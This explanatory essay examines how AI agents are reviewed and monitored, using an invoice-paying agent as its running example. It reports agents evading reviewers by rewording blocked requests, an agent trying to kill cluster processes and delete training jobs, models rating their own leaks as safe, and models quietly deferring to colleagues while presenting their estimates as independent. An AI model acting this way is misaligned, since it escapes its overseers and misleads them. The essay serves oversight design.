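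Letting the agent try again gives it a way around the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, and an agent words the same harmful request three different ways. If the reviewer is equally likely to catch each version, at least one gets through in 27% of cases, compared with 10% for a single attempt. OpenAI's system ends the run after repeated denials. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, goes back to asking the user about each action after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A furniture company could do something similar by sending an invoice to a person after its second rejection.

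### When the stop does the damage

Stopping half-finished work can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose the invoice agent marks an invoice as paid in the accounts and then sends the payment instruction to the bank. If the reviewer halts the run between those two steps, the books show a payment that never happened. The supplier hasn't been paid, and nobody at the company has a reason to check.

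The power to stop things can itself do harm. In one incident Anthropic describes from its own offices, Claude tried during a long session to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of programs running on a shared cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. A party with the power to stop all of those jobs could have done the same damage without being able to start anything. Similarly, the range safety officer at a rocket launch can destroy the rocket despite being unable to steer it.

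A reviewer that can only stop the agent can do no worse than delay work, but only if stopping leaves things in a safe state. The company can often arrange this. Stopping the agent at the gate, before it has touched the books or the bank, causes little more than a late payment. When several steps belong together, the gate can let through all of them or none. On a longer run, the agent can respond to a halt by finishing the current invoice and starting no more.

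Some tasks can't be stopped safely partway through. If the agent is moving the company's records to a new database, stopping it halfway leaves some records in the old database and some in the new one. The reviewer may then need the power to reverse the move, which is an action the agent did not propose. The company can limit that power by having someone else write and test the reversal beforehand, so that the reviewer decides only whether to run it.

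### The veto as a bargaining position

A reviewer who can refuse everything can also demand something in return for approval. He might use his power to stop payments to choose the company's timber supplier, by holding every timber invoice until the company switches to his brother-in-law's firm.

How well a reviewer's veto works depends on what happens after a refusal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed local votes in which an official, like the agent, proposes a budget and the voters, like the reviewer, can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. The official in their model wants as much money as possible, and so proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

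Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend £100,000 and dislikes an overspend as much as an equal underspend. If rejecting a proposal would leave spending at £80,000, she will accept anything up to £120,000. If rejecting it would leave spending at zero, she will accept up to £200,000, twice what she wants. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in worse condition.

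In this model the proposer has most of the power, and a veto is weakest when refusing would do the most harm. If the workshop will run out of timber tomorrow unless the supplier is paid today, the reviewer will probably approve a payment he doubts. A finance manager who understood this could get many questionable invoices approved by submitting them an hour before the deadline.

A veto also works in only one direction. In *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, Kiewiet and McCubbins examined the budgets of 43 US federal programs and agencies after the Second World War. They argued that a president can use the veto to hold spending below what Congress wants but not to push it higher, because he can reject a bill but not change it. Their data fit this well. By the same logic, the invoice reviewer can keep payments down but cannot make the company pay anyone.

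None of this fully answers the worry about the brother-in-law. A threat works only if the person making it could bear to carry it out, and a president usually suffers politically when an agency runs out of money. A salaried reviewer may lose nothing when a supplier goes unpaid, so his threat is more believable. Both models also assume everyone knows what everyone else wants, which is rarely true in an office.

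A company could copy the remedy Congress uses when a budget is late. Congress normally passes temporary funding by a set formula, roughly the lower of last year's rate and the rate in the pending bill. Kiewiet and McCubbins describe the formula as insurance against extortion by the committee that writes the bills, because everyone knows in advance what the funding will be if they fail to agree. At the furniture company, a held payment could pass to a second person after two working days, along with the reviewer's written reason. The payment should not go out automatically at that point, or the agent could get any payment through by waiting.

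### Stops that people learn to ignore

Of the reviewer's 67 stops, 49 were mistaken. The clerk who handles held payments will find nothing wrong with nearly three in four, and after a few weeks she may start releasing them without checking them.

Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company has since tried to measure it. It reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request per session with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the practice environment, so they may have been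 less careful than usual.

If the clerk were no more alert than those testers, about 16 of the 18 wrong payments that the reviewer stopped would go out anyway, a few days late. People also get rid of checks that annoy them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

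Letting the reviewer make corrections would not solve this, because he could spoil a correct payment at each of the 49 false alarms. Stopping fewer payments might help. Suppose he held only payments to a changed account number and apparent duplicates, and that this caught 15 of the 20 wrong payments along with 10 correct ones. He would miss 5 wrong payments instead of 2, but 15 of his 25 stops would be right, and a clerk who finds a real problem more often than not has a reason to keep checking. If she does, the company ends the month with 5 wrong payments, compared with about 18 if there had been 67 stops and she had given up reading them.

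## When the evaluator's judgement depends on the agent's

Suppose the forged email about the timber supplier's new bank details fools the invoice agent. The reviewer can only stop payments, and he reports to nobody in the finance department. But if he decides by reading the same email, it will probably fool him too. Both approvals will then be on record, and the company will pay the thief.

A reviewer can repeat the agent's errors even when its powers are separate from the agent's. The reviewer may see only evidence that the agent wrote. If the reviewer is an AI model, it may be the same model as the agent or a similar one. Either may defer to the other's opinion, or a human reviewer may trust the agent too readily. The harm depends on how often the two make the same errors.

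### What a second check is worth

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of the wrong payments. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if one checker's miss says nothing about the other's and 1 if they miss exactly the same payments. The share that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If p is 10%, 1% of wrong payments get past two independent checkers. If r is 0.5, 5.5% get past both, and the second checker catches only 45% of the wrong payments the first one missed, instead of 90%.

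The misses correlate because some errors are harder to spot than others. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each error its own probability of getting past a checker. A clumsy duplicate invoice might get past 1% of the time and a good forgery 90%. The chance that two checkers both miss is the average of the squares of these probabilities, which equals p² plus their variance. Dividing that variance by p(1 − p) gives r, and rearranging gives the formula above.

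Each additional checker of the same kind helps less, because the errors that survive the first few are the ones that this kind of checker tends to miss. In one of Han's examples, half of all answers are wrong and each checker misses 30% of the wrong ones. If the checkers were independent, 0.2% of the answers that pass five checks would be wrong, but when r is 0.3 the figure is 4.7%. If some errors fool this kind of checker every time, no number of such checkers will catch them. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

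The formula also takes p as fixed, although people may check less carefully when they know that someone else will check too.

### Evidence that the agent wrote

If the agent misreads a delivery note, its summary will contain the same mistake. A reviewer who reads only the summary will find nothing wrong, and a more capable reviewer would do little better.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an error by the coding agent of Lovable, a company that sells an AI app builder. The agent wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. No step in building and publishing an app caught the error, though anyone who had tried to get in without permission would probably have noticed it. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

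The remedy is to check the agent's claims against a source it cannot write to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a claim about a test should point to a recorded run of that test, and a claim about a changed file should point to the file itself. At the furniture company, the reviewer could ring the supplier and also look up the delivery in the warehouse's records.

The agent did not write the forged email either, so the source must also be out of reach of anyone who gains from the payment. A checker can also misread good evidence. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tests voice agents in simulated calls. A program and two language models checked the same calls, partly from records of what the agent's tools had done. They agreed on most points, but the program misread spoken postal codes, and the models' errors included overlooking a clause and giving a verdict that contradicted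 the evidence they quoted.

### A reviewer that is the same model, or a similar one

The easiest AI reviewer to set up is the agent's own model, asked to judge its work when it finishes. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in this role. Each model rated actions either in a fresh conversation, where they were presented only for assessment, or straight after taking them.

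In a coding test, models that rated code in a fresh conversation ranked a working piece of code above a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its code in its next reply and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply, mainly because the models gave broken code higher ratings. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document.

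Telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias came mostly from the action appearing earlier in the same conversation, so a company can remove most of it by starting a new conversation for each review. Giving the model more time to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

Self-preference, the tendency of a model judge to favour its own outputs over those of other models, persists in a fresh conversation. The bias varies widely between models. On one benchmark in *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied families of related models, which usually come from one developer. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the results differed from those of a balanced four-judge panel. That would matter if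 the furniture company used a model to choose between two invoice agents. Self-preference is not always a bias, though, since a strong model's answers may be the best.

When a model reviews a single payment, with no alternative to compare it with, the greater danger is that the model makes the same mistake as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

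The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not r. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model judges to check product labels for online shops, reports figures closer to r. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If those values held for payments and each reviewer missed 10% of wrong payments, two reviewers from the same family would both miss 5.8% of them, and two from different families would both miss 4.1%. Using different families would therefore help the company, but the rate would still be well above 1%.

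*SynthAVE* also calculates how many independent votes a panel of n judges is equivalent to, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between judges. For 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36, the result is about 2.6. The panel still did better than any single judge in it, but panels do not always do so. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

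*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the most direct test of adding a second model as a reviewer. Song ran 900 reviews of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, all written by one model and each containing five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another developer found 56.7%.

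Two reviews by the strong outside model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The outside model may therefore have helped because it was better at finding errors, whether or not it missed different ones from the original model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song's counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the misses of the mixed pair, close to the figure across model families in *SynthAVE*. A program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked its matches by hand, so the percentages are rough.

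Choosing a reviewer from a different family is also only a crude way to get different errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared random panels of nine judges with panels that had at most one judge from each family. The mixed panels were slightly better on two tasks and hardly better on a third.

### Giving way to an opinion

Even two checkers with different strengths provide only one judgement if one gives way whenever the other disagrees. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) measured how readily AI models give way in an audit.

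Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated what a fictional manufacturer should have set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case the company had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.9 million to $2 million. The model saw management's explanation, sometimes with three supporting documents, and gave its own estimate. It then received a message that someone considered the estimate too high or too low, without a reason. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). A control message only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate.

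Wang collected 9,050 replies from eight models in twelve settings, which differed in how much the model reasoned. The table gives the share of estimates that changed, averaged over "too high" and "too low".

| Setting | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO | Asked only to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Sol, high effort | 24% | 14% | 15% | 3% | 0% |
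| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 24% | 11% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 3% | 11% | 0% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 68% | 72% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 100% | 75% | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Average of all twelve settings | 60% | 39% | 45% | 15% | 13% |

On average, the client's unsupported opinion swayed the models hardly more often than a request to confirm did. The partner's opinion swayed them in most trials, though this varied enormously between models. The outside reviewer had about as much influence as the colleague, so the models were not simply favouring their own firm. Wang concludes that the models distinguished between people with a stake in the result and people without one.

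Some messages from the CFO also hinted at a job, mentioning that the company would be recruiting an associate controller next year and had been impressed with the model's work. Some from the partner hinted at promotion. Neither hint made any model yield more. Averaged over the twelve settings, 85% of the explanations that followed the job hint used words such as "threat" or "independence", compared with 41% after the promotion hint. Claude Opus used such words every time after the job hint and never after the promotion hint, and it referred the job hint to a superior in 97% of trials.

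The models recognised the client's hint as an attempt to influence them, but many treated a colleague's bare disagreement as a reason to redo the estimate. In their explanations, they usually derived the new figure from the case materials and did not mention the colleague. To anyone reading the final explanation, the model and the colleague would appear to have reached the same figure independently.

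This could happen at the furniture company if the finance manager told an AI reviewer that it was being too strict. It could also happen between two models. In the L3M system, an agent can defend an action that the reviewer has flagged as unsafe. This is useful if the agent has a good reason, but dangerous if the reviewer accepts any objection.

Wang suggests instructing the model to treat a challenge without evidence, whoever makes it, as a request for evidence, but did not test the instruction. A model that never changed its mind would be no better, because an auditor should respond to evidence. The models did so when the supporting documents were present: their first estimates were closer to the client's figure in every setting, and significantly so in eleven. The cases had no correct answer, so the study shows how often the models changed their estimates but not whether the changes made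 them wrong. A rule that only new evidence counts also depends on the evidence being reliable. The agent's note "new bank details verified" would look like new evidence to a reviewer who did not check it.

The company could also have the reviewer record a verdict before reading the agent's reasons or hearing from anyone else. The log would then show any later change and what prompted it. But the reasons sometimes contain a fact the reviewer lacks, such as the supplier's merger with another firm, so the first verdict will reject some good payments. There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. When Song withheld the original request from the outside reviewers, the scores of the two weaker models rose by 2 to 3 points, while the strongest model's hardly changed. Song did not test whether those gains could be due to chance, and a request is different from an agent's reasons.

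### People who trust the machine

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a defect. The participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%), even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

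Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also rated their thoroughness higher when they had caught the defect, so a company that wants to know whether reviewers have checked something would learn more from asking how thoroughly they checked than how confident they are.

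A visible failure may briefly make people more alert. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those numbers are too small to rely on, though they fit the fall in refusals that Anthropic saw over long sessions.

Better displays have not yet solved the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not noticeably more accurate.

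A human evaluator can still be useful if their errors differ from the machine's. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human working with a team of AI agents caught only 12% to 26% of the worker agents' errors in three experiments. But the agents often found problems through code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense.

The general version of the formula, for checkers with different miss rates, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model misses 10% of wrong payments and a person misses 61%, as in the programming study. If their misses were independent, together they would miss 6.1%. Replacing the person with a second model from the same family that missed only 10% would be only slightly better, at 5.8%. Full independence is unlikely, because a plausible forgery can fool both a person and a model. Independence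 also weakens when people have AI do their reading, as the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion did with the agents' records.

### Planting errors to measure what reviewers miss

Ordinary records do not show how many wrong payments a reviewer misses, because a missed error looks like a correct payment until a supplier complains. A company can measure this by planting errors, as Anthropic did when it slipped a dangerous command into each tester's session.

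Suppose the furniture company mixes 200 false invoices into the normal flow over a year. Two reviewers judge all of them without seeing each other's verdicts, and each misses 20, so p is 10%. If both missed the same 11, the joint miss rate is 5.5% and r is 0.5. If they shared only 2 misses, their errors would look independent. The gate has to hold the planted payments whatever the reviewers decide, or the test could send money to the wrong account. Even 200 invoices give only a rough answer, because with 11 joint misses the true joint miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to 10%.

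The choice of errors matters even more. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 8% of the hidden defects in one task and 75% in another, so a company could make its reviewers look very good or very bad by planting different errors. Han argues for testing a reviewer on the agent's own errors, because the reviewer may be good at catching random mistakes but bad at catching those the agent tends to make. Khullar and colleagues found such a gap when a model rated code in the same reply. It scored 99% on prepared examples and 89% on code it had just written.

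The best errors to plant are therefore copies of the agent's real past mistakes. But the company can copy only the mistakes that somebody eventually found, so the test will probably underestimate how much its reviewers miss.

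## What happens when the evaluated party chooses and pays its evaluator

Whoever picks the errors to plant can make a reviewer look good. The finance manager at the furniture company has a reason to do so, because her costs stay low as long as the invoice agent keeps running. Suppose the company wants an outside check on the agent and lets her choose the firm, agree the fee and decide whether to rehire it next year. The firm then depends on her for that income.

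The firm can favour her without lying, using only genuine tests and decisions it could defend. Suppose its test of an agent gives the wrong verdict one time in ten. The firm accepts every pass but repeats every fail once, because a fail will start an argument and might be a fluke. If the errors are independent, an agent that deserves to fail passes with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%, instead of 10%.

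### Five threats to a judgement

Accountants have a vocabulary for these pressures. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, or IESBA, sorts them into five threats, and all five could arise when an outside firm evaluates the invoice agent:

- Self-interest: the evaluator gains from one verdict. The firm wants the finance manager to renew its contract, so it counts doubtful payments as correct.
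- Self-review: the evaluator judges its own earlier work. The firm wrote the gate's payment rules in March, and in June it has to report on whether they work.
- Advocacy: the evaluator has already taken the client's side. The firm told the bank that the agent deserved a higher daily limit, and a bad report would now embarrass it.
- Familiarity: the evaluator has grown too close to the client. The same consultant has checked the agent for six years and takes the team's word for why the log has gaps.
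- Intimidation: someone puts pressure on the evaluator. The finance manager says she will cut off the firm's access to the log unless it drops a finding.

An evaluator under one of these threats may feel honest. IESBA (2022) therefore tells accountants to ask what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude about the threat.

A client can also get a favourable report by limiting what the evaluator checks. If the finance manager asks the firm to check only payments under £5,000, the firm may report accurately and still miss the worst problem. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers might mistake such limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai's company sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules for her competitors.

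A client's hint of a job offer did not sway the AI models in Wang's audit tests, but the finance manager could still try five models as reviewers and keep the one that objects least. The conflict of interest then affects the choice of evaluator, even if it doesn't sway any of the evaluators.

### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Some of the clearest evidence on payment comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

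This system already had safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

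The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. For 240 of them the audit rules stayed the same. For the other 233, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and typically about ten days later.
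- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported airborne particles above the legal limit in 7% of readings, while the colleges found them above it in 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant complying.

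Under the new rules, the share of false readings fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms signing up. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives made a large difference, although Bazerman and other psychologists had argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial.

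The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. A few very high readings account for part of this, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

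The regulator's penalties probably explain that pattern. When it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants up to one and a half times the limit. Honest evaluation changed plants' behavior mainly where someone with the authority to halt them was likely to use it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms together, so the experiment does not show which ones were effective. They argue that the reforms depend on one another. An auditor could collect the higher fee without measuring anything if no one repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors were not assigned at random. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules.

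Two years is also too short to tell whether plants would eventually have found a way to influence the colleges. And the method requires a measurement that a second party can repeat. The furniture company could repeat a test of whether its agent pays duplicate invoices, but no instrument measures whether a new AI model is safe to release.

### Enron's auditor

Enron, a Texas energy trader, used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and losses, and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

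Some of that other work was advice on the partnerships, so Andersen was auditing transactions it had helped to design. It also did internal auditing for Enron, and Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to how Enron accounted for some of its deals, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account. Andersen's relationship with Enron therefore involved self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation.

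Andersen's reputation was worth far more than Enron's fees, so the firm as a whole had good reason to audit strictly. But the partners who handled Enron gained directly from keeping the client, while everyone at the firm would share the harm from a ruined reputation. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, Andersen's clients had left and the firm had collapsed.

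The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an audit firm from selling an audit client most other services, including bookkeeping and internal auditing. The lead partner must hand over the audit after five years, and a firm cannot audit a company whose finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets its fee. The act also created an oversight board that inspects audit firms and can fine them.

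Audited companies still pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

### Ratings that the seller paid for

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank could go to a more compliant agency if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the top grade.

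This kind of shopping would bias the ratings even if every agency were honest. In the earlier example based on Sah and Stiglitz's model, a single screen passed a bad project 20% of the time. A bank that can ask three such agencies and publish only the best result has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting a bad security approved. The agencies then learn which standards win business and may lower their own.

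The US commission that investigated the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. Reckless lending and falling house prices also contributed to the crash of 2007, so Bradshaw (2021), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, goes too far in blaming it on the agencies' misconduct. An agency with no conflict of interest could still have used a bad model of house prices.

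Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single rating agency, the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

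In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge up front, so that the fee would no longer depend on the rating. But the bank still chose which agency to hire next time. Proposals to have a separate body choose the agency have made little progress in Congress. *Trouble Ahead for the Rating Agencies?* (Ivey, 2021) reports that Republicans on a House committee were unconvinced by the latest proposal.

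### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Boeing's own employees checked parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA lets manufacturers' staff approve parts of a design, partly because it has too few specialists to do everything itself. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed its employees who did this work through a unit of its own.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. A House committee later found that Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had known about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained,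 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure.

The evaluators Boeing employed had managers, colleagues and careers at the company, so they faced intimidation, familiarity and self-interest all at once, without Boeing having to pay for a favorable verdict. But Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA's own staff about MCAS. Moving every evaluator to the public payroll would not have solved that problem, because the FAA's staff were already on it.

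A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on the agency's behalf and protects them from interference by the manufacturer, but the manufacturer still pays them.

### Which remedy meets which threat

Each of the usual remedies deals with some of the five threats and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | Threats it reduces | Threats it leaves |
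|---|---|---|
| Ban on side services | Self-review, advocacy and the self-interest that comes from consulting fees | Self-interest in the evaluation fee |
| Rotation of evaluators | Familiarity | Self-interest, if the next client also prefers a lenient firm |
| Cooling-off period between working for the evaluator and working for the client | Familiarity, and self-interest in a future job | Self-interest in the current fee |
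| Appointment by a committee of the client's independent directors | Intimidation by managers | Self-interest, because the client still pays |
| Appointment by an outside body | Self-interest in being rehired, and intimidation | Self-review, if the firm once advised the client |
| Flat fees from a pool | Self-interest in pleasing the client | Self-interest in doing less work, and familiarity |
| Liability for bad evaluations | Self-interest, by making leniency costly | Familiarity and self-review, which the evaluator may not notice |

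A ban on side services would have removed a clear conflict of interest at Enron, although some studies of ordinary audits find no harm from such services. But the client would still pay for the audit itself, and a firm that earns $25 million a year from one client may be reluctant to lose it even if it sells that client nothing else.

Rotation looks weak on the evidence from Gujarat, where the three-year limit already applied under the old system, but a plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. Changing firms also loses what the previous auditor learned about the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and the same would probably apply to an evaluator who has to learn how a complicated agent works.

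Cooling-off rules are hard to apply in a field where most experts have worked for the companies they would judge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making evaluators' staff sell their holdings in AI companies, keeping people with recent industry jobs off the boards and capping the share of staff who come from the industry. Strict versions of these rules could leave an independent evaluator without the expertise to understand what it was testing.

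Who appoints the evaluator also matters. If the furniture company's directors chose the evaluator, the finance manager could no longer threaten to replace it. But the directors may also want the agent to keep running, because the savings benefit the whole company. An outside body would have less to gain, if AI companies did not fund or staff it.

Liability can counter an evaluator's incentive to please the party that pays it, but it is hard to set at the right level, because the evaluator may respond by withholding its ratings instead of rating more carefully. In 2010, Congress removed a rule that had shielded rating agencies from liability when bond sellers quoted their ratings in official sale documents. The agencies then refused to let sellers quote their ratings. Sales of new securities backed by loans stalled, and the SEC told sellers that they could leave the ratings out.

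### Would competing AI auditors repeat the ratings failure?

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that independent verification organisations should judge whether the largest AI companies keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed an early version with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In the scheme Hadfield and Clark set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators and audits their results. Companies must hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete for their business.

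The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers. Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under this and similar proposals, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

Scholl expects the result to resemble what happened with credit ratings. The rating agencies also had government approval, but a bank could still take its business to a more lenient one. A verifier that did more than the legal minimum would be slower and more expensive than its competitors, so it would lose clients. He does not expect penalties to correct this, because they come late and are often small. For example, the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000.

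Customers might not correct it either. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire inspections because their own building could burn. Scholl thinks some buyers of AI would see a lightly checked product as one with more useful features, since much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Assigning verifiers at random would prevent shopping for a lenient one, but he argues it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better safety tests.

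Supporters of licensing answer that the government would set the pass mark, so verifiers could not compete by lowering it. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield wrote that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how far they achieved public goals. Fathom goes further in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, claiming that competition drives "a race to the top on evaluations". According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the AI industry.

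These answers work only if the government can tell a strict verifier from a lenient one. It can for some risks. For example, if a verifier approves banks' fraud detection systems, a regulator can count the frauds that get through. But catastrophes are too rare for this, so a lenient verifier could have a perfect record until the first one happened.

In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argues that the government should license private verifiers instead of running the tests itself, because the tests do not exist yet and a market would attract the money and talent to develop them. That may well be right, but until the tests exist, the government has little to judge the verifiers by, and the developers who pay them will have the most influence over what counts as good work.

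Scholl's objection to random assignment is less convincing. The Gujarat auditors did not have to win over the plants, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A public body could reward AI verifiers for accuracy too, by giving each one models with deliberately hidden faults and sending more work to those that found the most. The verifiers would still compete, but for that body's approval instead of the developer's. This would work only for faults that somebody knows how to plant, so it would not reward a verifier for discovering a new kind of danger.

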